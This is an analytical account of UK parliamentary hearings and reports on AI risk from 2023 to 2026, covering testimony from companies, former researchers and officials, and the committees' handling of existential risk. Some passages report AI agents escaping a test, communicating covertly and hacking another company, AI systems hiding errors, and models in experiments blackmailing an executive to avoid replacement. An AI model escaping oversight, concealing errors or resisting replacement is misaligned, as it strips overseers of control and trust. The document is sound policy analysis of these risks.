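Outside Parliament, some company leaders had already gone much further. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The statement, from a research non-profit called the Center for AI Safety, gave no probability and proposed no law, so a company could endorse it without accepting any particular restriction.

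### Meta and Microsoft before the human rights committee

On 25 February 2026 Sherman, then Meta's deputy chief privacy officer for policy, and Badanes, Microsoft's general manager of tech for society, distanced themselves from that kind of warning. Sherman expected AI to keep improving step by step and did not think that "we're going to wake up one day, and the world is vastly different", according to Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK*. Badanes called existential harm "low-probability, high-impact", though Computer Weekly reports no figure from her. The Government had used almost the same words in its white paper three years earlier.

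Gradual progress would not by itself make AI safe. Cohen's argument requires a system that can seize control of its own feedback, and developers could reach that point in small steps. Going slowly mainly helps by giving people more time to notice a problem and respond.

Both companies also said they prepared for severe harm. Sherman told the committee that Meta evaluated its models for "chemical, biological, cyber security and autonomy risks" before and after deployment. Both witnesses described consulting outside experts and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. They also wanted to work with governments, because governments have intelligence about threats that companies cannot see.

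Their requests about rules were more about consistency than strictness. Badanes said that developers build, test and deploy advanced AI across many borders, and she worried that differing national approaches were failing to address the risks everyone wanted to solve. Sherman said that Meta did not build separate models for different countries. Both welcomed more harmonised global standards. A single standard would save a worldwide company money whether it was strict or lax, so a company's support for one is little evidence of how much regulation it would accept.

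Computer Weekly paraphrased Badanes as saying that "strong but proportionate" regulation would help people trust AI enough to use it. Witnesses answered cautiously when the committee asked for something more definite. Members noted that researchers had left large companies over safety and asked whether voluntary safeguards were sufficient. Sherman replied that companies had "clear internal reporting mechanisms" and encouraged dissent, but he did not call for binding global treaties.

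Neither Badanes nor Sherman proposed a specific law on who should be responsible when someone is harmed after relying on a chatbot. Badanes said accountability belonged "where there's meaningful control", which might mean the developer, the business using the model or a malicious user. Sherman agreed that a court would probably need to examine several parties. The Joint Committee on Human Rights later concluded that developers had far too much freedom to pass liability to the businesses that deploy their systems.

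Badanes also compared AI to nuclear regulation, describing the latter as a similarly hard problem that society had resolved. Osborne had made the same comparison in 2023. But governments regulate nuclear technology through licences, inspections and treaties, which is much more than either executive requested.

### The business committee's questions

By autumn 2026, MPs had real incidents to ask about. According to Onwurah's letter for the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, the OpenAI agents (AI systems built to carry out tasks on their own) that escaped a test in July had communicated through an unsanctioned message board and hacked Hugging Face. In September, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents under a new framework for reporting misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what a system's developers or users want. These included AI systems hiding errors, according to The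 Irish Times' *‘You do not answer to corporations or governments’* (2026).

Koopman (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic summoned to parliament as AI fears grow*, described the letters that the business committee published on 22 September as a summons, but they were only invitations. Alongside them, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee gave examples of what it might ask:

- Should companies decide for themselves whether a model is powerful enough to need independent testing, or should the law require tests before release?
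- Would they accept compulsory reporting of serious incidents, such as a model deceiving people, evading safeguards, copying itself without permission or slipping out of human control?
- What stops rival companies or countries from cutting back on safety to get ahead, and which international requirements should be compulsory?

Any rule that applies only to powerful models has a weakness if developers decide which of their own models are powerful, because they then also decide whether the rule applies to them.

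OpenAI's disclosures illustrate what was at stake in the choice between voluntary and mandatory disclosure. Under a voluntary framework, the company chooses which incidents to disclose and when, and it can stop at any time. A legal duty would remove much of that choice. Regulators would still depend on the company's staff to recognise and record incidents, which is one reason the treatment of employees who raise concerns matters.

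### Four researchers on the first panel

The first witnesses at the 13 October hearing were Daniel Kokotajlo, Aengus Lynch, Steven Adler and Geoffrey Irving. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee described evidence from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns, but did not say who had worked at which company. Kokotajlo and Adler had been researchers at OpenAI. Irving had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and then as chief scientist of AISI. AISI's director appeared two hours after him on the officials' panel. Lynch had led experiments, published by Anthropic in 2025, in which AI models playing a company's email assistant sometimes blackmailed a fictional executive who planned to replace them.

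Jacob Coxon was also missing from the witness list for this hearing. Koopman (2026) had reported in September, in *Former Anthropic researcher behind 'AI could kill us' warning*, that Coxon had been invited to give evidence to Parliament.

Kokotajlo told MPs that "the risk tolerance across the industry is catastrophically high", Koopman (2026) reported in *AI firms taking 'catastrophically high' risks, ex-OpenAI researcher warns MPs*. He said companies were developing increasingly powerful models without knowing how to control them, and that he had resigned because he no longer believed OpenAI would act responsibly in pursuing superintelligence. He was judging how much danger companies are willing to accept rather than estimating the likelihood of a catastrophe.

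He also alleged that OpenAI staff had faced pressure to play down their concerns. He said he had felt pressure to "mince my words a bit" in public, and that the company had stopped the publication of some internal research and forecasts. Adler described resistance within OpenAI to calling its technology "dangerous", and remarked that whether it is dangerous "does not depend on whether you call it dangerous". Both men were describing a workplace they knew first-hand, and internal documents could confirm or refute much of what they said, which makes this part of their evidence easier to check than any prediction about superintelligence.

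Adler's account can be reconciled with the extinction statement that OpenAI's chief executive signed in 2023, while Adler still worked there. The statement concerned AI in general, whereas a company that calls its own product dangerous may put off customers and invite lawsuits.

According to the summary of Koopman's article, a former OpenAI researcher told the hearing that someone at Anthropic had considered "a five per cent chance of AI plotting against humanity". MPs therefore heard the estimate second-hand. It is unclear from the wording whether the employee meant an existing model or a future one, and whether the plot would work. If one such plot in ten succeeded, for instance, the chance of disaster by this route would be 0.5%, which would still be an extraordinary risk to take with everyone's lives. The 5% is also not comparable with Yampolskiy's 90%, which concerned how soon advanced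 AI would arrive.

### Four companies on the second panel

The committee put the researchers' evidence to the companies immediately afterwards. OpenAI's only witness was Duff Gordon, its head of policy for Europe, the Middle East and Africa. The company told MPs that more incidents of AI going rogue might come to light. *MI5 opens an AI threat centre* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the words "I cannot assure the committee". In February, Sherman and Badanes had discussed severe harm as something their companies planned for, but OpenAI was now answering for systems that had already escaped a test and broken into another company.

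OpenAI and Anthropic both urged the MPs to regulate AI, according to InternetUA's *OpenAI та Anthropic закликали британських законодавців регулювати ШІ* (2026), a short Ukrainian report that relays an account in Wired. OpenAI had already supported regulation in May 2023, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the US Senate to require licences for the most powerful models.

A company that asks for regulation in general terms also leaves most of the committee's questions unanswered. It could support compulsory incident reports but oppose independent tests before release. It could accept the tests but object to a regulator with the power to halt a model, which might cost it far more in lost revenue. The committee's published questions did not mention such a power, but its report five weeks later listed the lack of one among the gaps in UK law.

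Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee, said the next day that MPs had heard "disarray among the tech giants over the rules needed to keep us safe". He did not specify in his statement which rules the companies disagreed about. Byrne was arguing for new rules at the time, and their disagreement helped his case because ministers could not simply wait for the industry to agree on its own standards.

Sherman's evidence in February suggests what some of the disagreement may have been about. He had defended internal safeguards and praised the UK's existing approach as "a global model", whereas OpenAI and Anthropic were now asking Parliament to act. Meta had also released many of its models with open weights, so strict rules on irreversible releases could affect it more than companies that sell access to closed models. These differences make a split plausible, but Sherman's position could have changed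 in the eight months between the hearings.

### What the witnesses stood to gain

The company witnesses were paid to represent their employers, and large developers can benefit from regulation that smaller competitors struggle to afford. OpenAI's refusal to rule out more incidents deserves more weight than its request for regulation, because the refusal made the company look worse. But the refusal was also prudent, since the Commons can admonish a witness who misleads a committee, and nobody could safely promise that no further incidents would emerge.

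Anthropic's witness, Lord Booth-Smith, had been Rishi Sunak's chief of staff when ministers published the 2023 white paper. In her September letter, Onwurah objected to a similar move by Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister. He had accepted a global lobbying role at Anthropic and intended to remain chair of ARIA, a public body that funds research, much of it related to AI. Onwurah called this "a clear conflict of interest" and asked what would prevent Anthropic from obtaining commercially valuable information through him. Former officials' knowledge of how policy works can make their evidence to committees better informed, but it also makes them more effective lobbyists.

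The former staff were freer to criticise, but they had interests of their own. Kokotajlo ran the AI Futures Project, Adler had co-founded Guidelight AI Standards and Irving had co-founded Resolution. Organisations that work on AI risks or standards may attract more money and attention as public concern grows. However, when Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth as a result. OpenAI later said it would not take the shares away. His refusal is good evidence that he was sincere, though he could still be wrong about the risk.

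A panel of former staff cannot show how common their view is within a company. People who resign over safety found the risks unacceptable, but colleagues with the same information may have stayed because they judged it differently or hoped to improve matters from inside. Former staff's knowledge also goes out of date. Adler acknowledged that OpenAI's culture might have changed since he left almost two years earlier.

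One of the central findings in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's November report is that frontier AI is advancing faster than people's ability to manage its risks. The report supports this with answers to questions numbered between 6 and 23. Those answers almost certainly came from the four researchers on the first panel, who spoke first on the inquiry's opening day.

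## What officials and security advisers told the committees

Serving civil servants who give evidence to select committees speak for ministers, so they can explain a policy but will not normally say whether they agree with it. Former officials and outside advisers can say what they think. In 2023 the frankest answers came from Sir Patrick Vallance and Lord Sedwill, who had already left government, and Matt Clifford, who had two days left in his role.

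### Vallance on the pace of AI

Sir Patrick Vallance stepped down as Government Chief Scientific Adviser in April 2023, after five years, and answered questions from the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee on 3 May. Katherine Fletcher MP asked whether the speed of AI's progress had surprised him. The committee's transcript, *Sir Patrick Vallance* (2023), records his answer that it had surprised everyone. He said large generative models were doing things that "even people very close to the field" had not been sure they would do, and were doing them sooner and in different ways than expected.

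Vallance's background was in medicine and drug development, so he was probably passing on what specialists had told him. Even so, his answer is hard to reconcile with the white paper the Government had published five weeks earlier, while he was still in office. That paper listed an existential threat from AGI among dangers of "low probability". If the specialists had recently misjudged what the current models would do, the Government needed a better reason than it gave for its confidence about later ones.

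He told MPs that AI raised three problems for society. The most immediate was how people would know what was true. The second was the effect on jobs, which he said could be as big as that of the industrial revolution. The third was what would happen when models "start to do things that you really did not expect", which he thought might be a longer-term question. He gave no probability for that, but advised the committee to find out why people disagreed about how far it could go and what they were assuming. Cohen's argument, for example, assumes that developers will build systems that plan over the long term, and a member who had noticed that could ask the companies whether they were doing so.

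Vallance's views on policy were close to the Government's. He favoured regulating the uses of AI and leaving the advance of the technology alone. Graham Stringer MP asked whether a pause in development would be a mistake because China would carry on, and Vallance replied that "unilaterally falling behind" did not seem very sensible. In that answer he did not address whether a pause observed by every country would be sensible, and he had just said that no country could protect itself alone. He doubted that Britain should spend public money on a rival to the big companies' models. He thought it needed the ability to probe those models and find their weaknesses, a job that AISI took on six months later.

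### Sedwill on nuclear weapons and national risks

Lord Sedwill, a former National Security Adviser, appeared before the Lords committee on AI in weapon systems on 8 June 2023. He declared that he sat on the board of BAE Systems, an arms manufacturer that had also sent the committee evidence. Baroness Hodgson asked whether it was useful to speak of an arms race in AI. Sedwill replied that nuclear weapons had been the great change in military doctrine in the past century, because mutually assured destruction meant that wars could not be fought. He said of AI, "I do not think we should see AI as being as significant as that" (Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee, 2023). He thought AI might make the nuclear problem "more potent".

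He was comparing how two technologies affect the way states fight, not how likely either is to kill everyone. His answer therefore does not contradict Osborne, who had used nuclear weapons as an example of a danger that governments had managed to control together.

Sedwill's test for AGI was one of the strictest that any witness proposed. Before such a system was "allowed out of the lab", he wanted an auditable assurance that it would follow instructions and could not harm people by acting or failing to act. He took these conditions from the laws of robotics in a 1942 short story by Isaac Asimov. He said developers should give "not just statistical confidence but complete confidence", though he admitted that he was well beyond his area of expertise.

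The other witness, Hugh Durrant-Whyte, explained why testing could not provide that. He directed a data science centre at the University of Sydney and had worked at the Ministry of Defence. He said a self-driving car can meet an infinite number of situations, so no amount of testing can show that its software will work in all of them. A mathematical proof of what an algorithm will do could give an absolute guarantee, but he said that discipline was only emerging and would not be ready soon. If both men were right, Sedwill's condition would have kept any AGI in the laboratory for years. Neither drew that conclusion, and Durrant-Whyte thought the whole subject "hugely overhyped" and regarded AI as applied statistics with more data and computing power.

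When Lord Fairfax asked about nuclear weapons, Sedwill said he could imagine an almost entirely autonomous missile defence, because hypersonic missiles leave so little time to respond, but he ruled out anything similar for the nuclear deterrent. He considered it essential to keep "positive political control, not just positive human control". Elected leaders would have to make the decision to launch, and an officer's approval of a machine's recommendation would not be enough. This is why each new Prime Minister writes letters of last resort to the commanders of the nuclear submarines.

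Lord Houghton, a former head of the armed forces, suggested that AI posed far greater risks to the country outside formal warfare, through attacks on elections, energy supplies and infrastructure. Sedwill agreed, but said that if he were writing the National Risk Register, he would probably not enter AI as a single risk. He would check which existing entries AI made worse, then add new ones where it had made a danger real, as with deepfakes in elections. He defined risk as "threat minus capability", so a country facing AI-assisted attackers has to improve its defences just to stay as safe as before. Lord Browne pointed out that the latest register, from 2020, mentioned AI once, in a passage about the future of work.

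The National Cyber Security Centre, the part of the intelligence agency GCHQ that helps organisations defend their computers, also saw AI as strengthening existing threats. It published *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* in January 2024, shortly before the Lords communications committee reported. The centre judged that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks over the next two years, mainly by improving attackers' existing methods. This was an official assessment, whereas Sedwill spoke only for himself.

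Going through the register entry by entry works well for misuse, because the register already lists criminals and hostile states. But an official who starts from the existing entries may overlook loss of control, because an AI system that its operators cannot stop does not make an older risk worse.

### What the Bletchley summit had agreed

The Commons science committee questioned Clifford and Emran Mian on 8 November 2023, six days after the Bletchley summit ended. Clifford, a technology investor, had been one of the Prime Minister's two representatives in preparing for the summit. Mian, a civil servant, was director general for digital technologies at DSIT. Clifford described four substantive outcomes of the summit, according to the UK Parliament transcript.

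| Outcome | Who agreed to it | What it committed them to |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries, including the United States and China | A shared public statement about frontier AI and its risks, with no formal obligations |
| "State of the Science" report | The same 28 countries | Nominating experts for a review of the evidence before the next summit, without policy recommendations |
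| Testing before release | Nine AI companies, the G7 countries, Australia, Singapore and South Korea | Government tests of the next generation of models for the most extreme risks |
| Further summits | South Korea and France, as hosts | Meetings after about six and twelve months |

The scientific report, which Yoshua Bengio was to chair, drew on the model of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Aaron Bell MP worried that a document needing the agreement of 28 countries would immediately be out of date. Clifford shared the concern and said it was why the next summit would take place in six months rather than a year.

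Bell also asked why China had not joined the agreement on testing. Clifford said there had been no disagreement, and that the organisers had always planned to discuss testing only with "like-minded" countries. He explained that testing is intrusive and requires cooperation on security, and that Chinese companies did not serve customers outside China. The second reason is now less convincing. In its November 2026 report, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned that Chinese developers were producing more open-weight models, which are cheap, easy to adopt and difficult to control after release.

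Clifford explained the hurry by pointing to the rising cost of training. OpenAI had reportedly spent about $60 million on training GPT-4, the model behind the paid version of ChatGPT, and he expected the models of 2024 to cost between 10 and 100 times as much. He said that greater investment produced more capable systems, but that nobody, including the company building a system, could predict what it would be able to do. Vallance had described the same uncertainty in May, and Clifford gave it as a reason for the Government to test models itself.

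### How Clifford and Mian ranked the risks

Clifford considered the danger from existing models "relatively low". He thought it was an open question whether anyone could use one to plan a biological attack from start to finish or to carry out a large cyber attack. He was more concerned about the next generation, and about what would happen as people handed over more economic and social processes to AI.

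He refused to sort the risks into short-term and long-term, because much more powerful models might arrive within a year. He also counted bias as a safety risk. At the summit, researchers from the new institute had shown that a model gave less ambitious advice when the user's wording suggested they were working class.

Stephen Metcalfe MP asked whether AI might become sentient. Clifford thought this extremely unlikely but also irrelevant, because people killed by a robot "do not really care whether it is sentient or not". He did not expect AGI in 2024 or 2025, but he said that very intelligent people at the forefront of the field thought it "totally possible" within the decade. He said the country needed to prepare. Like most of his answers about the technology, this was a personal judgement. He gave no probability and did not say what the preparations should include beyond the summit, which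 he called a small step.

Mian said that the conflict between civil society groups worried about the present and companies worried about extinction had been "massively oversold". He said that companies also worked on bias and that the summit had included groups with many different interests.

His account of policy still kept the two apart. When Rebecca Long Bailey MP asked why the UK was not following the European Union's approach, Mian said the gap had been "on the safety side", where the Government was investing heavily, and that "non-safety issues" arising from the use of AI would stay with existing regulators. A few minutes later Greg Clark, the chair, asked whether bias in software that screens tenants was a safety issue, and Mian replied that safety included problems that were already present. Officials thus used "safety" broadly when describing their concerns and narrowly when describing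 their new spending. The narrow sense is the better guide to their priorities, because the institute had £100 million for that financial year and the next, and the Government had promised to continue that level of funding to the end of the decade.

Clark pointed out that the US Vice-President had said the planned American safety institute would issue technical guidance to regulators on matters such as discrimination and the labelling of AI-generated content. Mian said it was too early to say whether the British institute would do the same, but he denied that the UK had fallen behind.

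### How testing would work, and what would happen if a company refused

Until then, developers had tested their own models. OpenAI spent six months testing GPT-4 before release, mostly with its own staff, and Clifford thought this had been responsible. He saw two reasons why it would not be enough in future. First, private companies do not know enough about the most serious cyber and biological threats to test for them, because much of that knowledge is secret. Second, OpenAI had faced no serious competitor at the time, whereas a company with rivals close behind would lose customers with each extra month of testing.

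Under the new arrangement, governments would test a model in whatever form the public would receive it. If people would use it through a chatbot, testers would too. If customers could fine-tune it (train it further on their own data), testers would need to do the same, since fine-tuning might make the model more dangerous. For an open-weight model, they would need access to the whole model. Metcalfe asked whether a model might learn from the testers' questions and pass on something useful to a terrorist. Clifford said the agreements gave the institute "logging-free access", so no company could use the institute's questions to train a later version.

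For this reason the Government had not asked for the parameters of closed models. Testing the public version is a reasonable way to find out what a malicious customer could do. It reveals much less about what a model might do inside the company before release, when staff may give it more freedom and fewer safeguards. The OpenAI agents' escape from a test in July 2026 showed that this danger was real, and the business committee later included weak controls on internal use among the gaps in UK law.

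Dawn Butler MP asked whether any of this was binding. Clifford said that the Declaration was not a treaty and that the companies' promise was not a law. "In theory, they can renege and walk away from it tomorrow," he said, though he believed that they had entered into it in good faith. Neither he nor Mian described a penalty for a company that refused, or any power to delay a model that failed. Three leading developers had agreed during the summer to give access, but the detailed contracts, which involved commercial and security complications, were still under negotiation.

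Tracey Crouch MP said she found some of the evidence about AI "quite frightening" and that the answers were not filling her with confidence. She asked why the King's Speech, which had set out the Government's legislative plans the day before, contained no AI bill. Mian said the Government had not seen evidence that regulators lacked the powers they needed. When she asked if he was ruling out an Act, he said it was not his place as an official to do so and that he was "playing back" current Government policy.

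That policy depended on someone having looked for the evidence. Clark asked whether the Electoral Commission had the powers to stop deepfakes from disrupting an election, and Mian did not know. Mian said that the Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, needed no new powers. When Clark asked for the assessment behind this, Mian offered to cover the point later, in a letter or in the reply to the white paper consultation. Clark said it would be a bizarre coincidence if no regulator's powers needed adjusting for AI. Mian replied that the law had been changing, and cited the Online Safety Act, which had become law two weeks earlier.

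Clifford supported him, arguing that most AI changes the scale of familiar problems rather than their nature, so regulators need more skills and staff more than they need new powers. A regulator that can already act against a faked photograph of an MP can act against a deepfake, if it can keep up. He accepted that existing regulators might not be enough for the most capable general-purpose models, where he thought AISI could make a unique contribution. But AISI had no powers either, and for these models the Government was relying on a promise that he had just said the companies could break.

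### Three officials in October 2026

Nearly three years later, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee put similar questions to Henry de Zoete, AISI's director; Cat Little, the permanent secretary at the Cabinet Office; and Alexandra Jones, a director general at the business department. They were the last of three panels on 13 October 2026, according to the committee. All three were serving officials, so their statements on legislation gave the Government's position.

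On 7 September the Business and Trade Committee (2026) wrote to de Zoete to complain that its July request for a meeting with AISI had not been confirmed until that week. The committee called the request central to the evidence it needed for its inquiry into AI and the workforce.

In his statement describing disarray among the companies, published by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, Byrne also said that senior officials had admitted the Government was undecided about the form and timing of any action. "Admission" was his word, and it may make the officials sound more reluctant than they were. Their answer was consistent with what Narayan (2026), the AI minister, had written to Byrne three weeks earlier, that the Government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In 2023 Mian had told MPs that ministers had decided against a bill for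 the time being. By 2026 ministers were considering legislation again, so officials could no longer defend a decision not to legislate.

Companies had nevertheless let AISI test more than 30 models by October 2025, according to a parliamentary answer from Narayan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*. In June 2026 a minister told the Lords that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations to have had Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). This is more access than MPs might have expected after Clifford's warning about reneging, but the 2025 count covers only models that companies chose to hand over, not those they released without asking AISI. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities but argue that its access has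 been under threat because it depends on companies' goodwill.

The security services' public warnings had also become more specific. On the day of the hearing Sir Ken McCallum, the director general of MI5, used his annual speech on threats to describe rogue actors' interest in using AI for reconnaissance, methods of attack and biological weapons. He was not speaking as a witness, but the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee relied on the speech in its report. Interest is a weaker warning sign than ability, but in 2023 Clifford had discussed such attacks only as something that future models might make possible, while McCallum was describing people who wanted to carry them out.

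At the end of November, de Zoete and his fellow director, Nate Burnikell, wrote to the Prime Minister in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), AISI's technical view by then was that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof they would work on more powerful systems. The Government's own testers were now reporting that nobody could yet provide the complete confidence Sedwill had wanted before an AGI left the laboratory.

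## How the Commons science committee weighed existential risk in 2023 and 2024

The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee heard 24 witnesses before agreeing its interim report on 19 July 2023. One of them, Cohen, said that superhuman AI could kill everyone. The committee discussed that possibility in the report but did not say how likely it was. In its final report, in May 2024, it accepted the Government's opinion that the probability was low.

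### Twelve challenges, with extinction last

The committee organised its interim report, published on 31 August 2023, around twelve "challenges" that it thought any system for governing AI must meet. It kept the same twelve in the same order in the final report and suggested a response to each, which it described as a starting point for policy.

| | Challenge | Problem, August 2023 | Suggested response, May 2024 |
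|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bias | AI can introduce or perpetuate biases that society finds unacceptable | Test systems independently before use and publish figures on bias |
| 2 | Privacy | AI can identify people and use their information in ways the public does not want | Balance privacy against benefits in each setting, and penalise or ban systems that break the rules |
| 3 | Misrepresentation | AI can fake a person's behaviour, opinions or character | Hold to account those who make fakes and those who let them spread |
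| 4 | Access to data | Few organisations hold the very large datasets that powerful AI needs | Give start-ups access to public data, perhaps through a national data bank |
| 5 | Access to compute | Few organisations have enough computing power | Study the case for a national computing cluster |
| 6 | Black box | Some models cannot explain their results | Accept this, and test what the models produce |
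| 7 | Open source | Open code may help innovation, while closed code may concentrate power but be easier to regulate | Keep the market diverse enough for both |
| 8 | Copyright | Some AI uses other people's work | Negotiate a licensing system |
| 9 | Liability | It is unclear who pays when a third party does harm with AI | Publish guidance, and legislate where appropriate |
| 10 | Employment | AI will disrupt jobs | Educate and retrain workers |
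| 11 | International coordination | AI is global, so its governance must be too | Cooperate, but do not aim for a single global regime |
| 12 | Existential | "Some people think that AI is a major threat to human life" | Do not ignore the risk, but concentrate on the here and now |

Greg Clark, the chair, said that no one risk in the interim report was a priority and that they "all have to be addressed together", The Independent reported. Listing extinction last of the twelve problems therefore does not show that the committee thought it mattered least. The wording is better evidence of the committee's view. It described the other eleven problems in its own voice, writing for example that AI "can introduce or perpetuate biases" and "will disrupt the jobs that people do", but attributed the twelfth to "some people".

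The twelfth challenge continues: "if that is a possibility, governance needs to provide protections for national security". The Government had already met that condition by accepting in its white paper that an existential threat was possible. But protecting national security usually means protecting a country from hostile states, terrorists and spies. Such protections would help if someone used AI to make a biological weapon, but much less if a company in a friendly country lost control of a system that then threatened everyone.

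Clark said little about extinction in public. In *AI offers significant opportunities but twelve governance challenges must be addressed* (2023), the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's press release for its interim report, he spoke of risks "ranging from personal privacy to national security". The Government organised the Bletchley summit around the twelfth challenge, existential risk from frontier AI. In a statement the committee issued as the summit closed, Clark reminded ministers that this was "just one of the 12" challenges, and the committee used the headline to call for the same urgency on near-term problems.

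### Paragraphs 82 to 88

The committee discussed existential risk in seven of the interim report's 124 paragraphs. It introduced the subject in paragraph 82 together with the "international security implications" of AI, and did not separate the two in the rest of the passage.

The committee began with Ian Hogarth, an investor who had written that "God-like AI" could bring about "the obsolescence or destruction of the human race". The Government had since made him chair of its Foundation Model Taskforce, which later became AISI. The committee then wrote that Matt Clifford, the Government adviser, thought "such a prospect" would soon be realistic. But in the words it quoted, Clifford was talking about threats that could kill "many humans, not all humans", from the models he expected in two years' time. The committee presented his warning of a possible catastrophe as support for a prediction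 of extinction, though someone could easily accept his warning without accepting Hogarth's.

In paragraph 83 the committee cited a written submission from Whittlestone and Moulange, who had suggested that AI could threaten security through new biological or chemical weapons, unintended escalation of a conflict, or the weakening of nuclear deterrence. In paragraph 84 it recalled Lord Sedwill's comparison of AI with nuclear weapons, and added his opinion that AI was "the future of defence capability" and that the UK had to be at the forefront. That opinion is an argument for developing military AI quickly, and is relevant to whether AI might kill everyone only because some people would expect such a race to increase the danger.

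The committee returned to extinction in paragraph 85. It noted disagreement over whether the risks that researchers and developers had highlighted in the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of May 2023 were realistic. It then reported that Osborne believed "such predictions could come to pass" and saw the control of nuclear weapons as a template. Osborne had given that evidence in January, four months before the statement, in a hearing about Cohen's argument.

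Cohen himself appears only in paragraph 86 of the interim report, where the committee quoted his example of the button on Mars. It added that countries would find it hard to agree on the risks and on a system of inspection like those for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The committee included how Cohen hoped governments might avoid a disaster but left out his explanation of why an advanced AI might be dangerous. Vallance had advised the same MPs in May to find out why people disagreed and what they were assuming, but in these paragraphs the committee recorded only that people disagreed.

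Paragraph 87 covers the sceptics. The committee first cited the white paper's description of existential risks from AGI as "high impact but low probability". It then quoted Joelle Pineau, a vice-president at Meta, who said that concentrating on AGI "takes the oxygen out of the room" for other discussions. It ended by quoting Will Douglas Heaven, an editor at *MIT Technology Review*: "if something sounds like bad science fiction, maybe it is". Pineau was objecting to the attention that AGI received, which does not show that the risk is small, and Heaven's line is a joke without a supporting argument.

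The committee had heard better reasons for doubt in its own hearings. An earlier chapter reported that Mihaela van der Schaar, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, had contrasted board games with the National Health Service, where data is messy and the environment changes "according to rules we cannot really predict". If a system struggles to plan hospital logistics, it is far from being able to outwit governments. The committee could have weighed this evidence against Cohen's argument and asked how long the difficulty was likely to last, but it did not use the evidence here.

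It also did not explore a disagreement within the Government. Ministers had described the danger as improbable in March, then in June appointed a taskforce chair who had publicly warned of the destruction of the human race. Both facts appear in this passage, five paragraphs apart. The two positions are compatible, since a government may sensibly prepare for something unlikely, but the committee's job is to examine the department, and it could have asked ministers whether their opinion had changed.

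The only recommendation, in paragraph 88, is that the Government address each of the twelve challenges through domestic policy and international engagement. The word "existential" does not appear in the list of 22 conclusions and recommendations that ends the report. There is a case for this restraint, since the MPs had no technical expertise of their own to settle a dispute between scientists, and a numerical estimate of the risk would have looked more precise than their evidence allowed. They could still have named the questions on which the risk depended, such as whether developers were building systems that plan over the long term.

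### Where the thirteen footnotes lead

Footnotes 145 to 157 of the interim report cover the whole passage on existential risk. They fall into five groups according to where each source appeared.

| Source | Footnotes | Number | Used for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press | 146, 147, 154, 156, 157 | 5 | Hogarth, Clifford, the difficulty of a treaty, Pineau, Heaven |
| The inquiry's own evidence | 148, 152, 153 | 3 | Whittlestone and Moulange, Osborne, Cohen |
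| Government publications | 145, 155 | 2 | Hogarth's appointment, the white paper |
| Evidence to the Lords committee on AI in weapon systems | 149, 150 | 2 | Sedwill |
| Non-profit organisation | 151 | 1 | The May 2023 statement on extinction |

Some of these classifications are debatable. Clifford was advising the Government when *The Times* quoted him, so his remark could count as an official's view, even though it reached the committee through a newspaper. Hogarth wrote his *Financial Times* article two months before his appointment. However the notes are classified, only three of the thirteen cite evidence given to this inquiry.

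The committee worked differently in the section on bias, where all nine footnotes cite the inquiry's own submissions and hearings. Timing probably explains much of the difference. According to UK Parliament, the deadline for written evidence was 25 November 2022, a few days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Osborne and Cohen spoke the following January. All five press articles were published between April and June 2023, when warnings about extinction became front-page news. By then the committee was holding hearings on the creative industries and facial recognition.

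Even an accurate newspaper quotation does not let MPs ask the speaker what they meant. In an evidence session, they could have asked Clifford how AI might kill many people within two years, or asked Pineau whether she thought the danger was small or just a distraction. Clifford did give evidence in November 2023, after the interim report. The witness lists in the two reports do not include Hogarth, Pineau or Heaven.

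The count gives a headline the same weight as an hour of testimony, and it does not measure how much the MPs believed any of their sources. But it shows that on this challenge the committee relied mostly on a debate taking place elsewhere.

### "Akin to other technologies"

The interim report contains one formal conclusion about what AI can become, the second of 22. In paragraph 16, the committee warned against treating the technology as magic and denied that it produces "sentient machines capable of self-improvement and independent decisions". The committee called AI "akin to other technologies", because "humans instruct a model or tool" and then use what it produces.

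The paragraph has no footnote, and the evidence just before it is mixed. Osborne had said that AI was very far from human-level intelligence, but he had also called predicting the future "a mug's game" and described repeated cases of the technology "vastly exceeding" reasonable expectations. Vallance had said that everyone was surprised. In paragraph 15 the committee itself concluded that the rate of development had surprised "even well-informed observers", which is a reason to be careful about predicting what AI will be unable to do next.

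Paragraph 16 was a fair description of the chatbots people were using in the summer of 2023. It could also be read as a statement about AI in general, because it refers to "the technology" without giving a date or a qualifier such as "yet". On that reading, it would rule out what Hogarth and Cohen feared, and the committee would have settled the twelfth challenge in its second chapter without citing any evidence. The committee was more careful when it opened the report with a paragraph written by ChatGPT, which it said showed that AI was "not yet a perfect substitute" for existing ways of working.

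The committee also conflated sentience, the ability to make plans and act on them, and the ability to help design a successor. A machine could have either ability without being sentient. Cohen's argument needs a system that plans and acts, not a conscious one, so denying that AI is sentient does not rebut it.

Paragraph 16 fits well with treating extinction as a national security issue. If people always instruct AI and decide what to do with the results, the danger comes from the people giving the instructions, so a government should worry about enemies and criminals. This reasoning leaves no obvious place for loss of control.

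### The case for a "tightly-focussed" Bill

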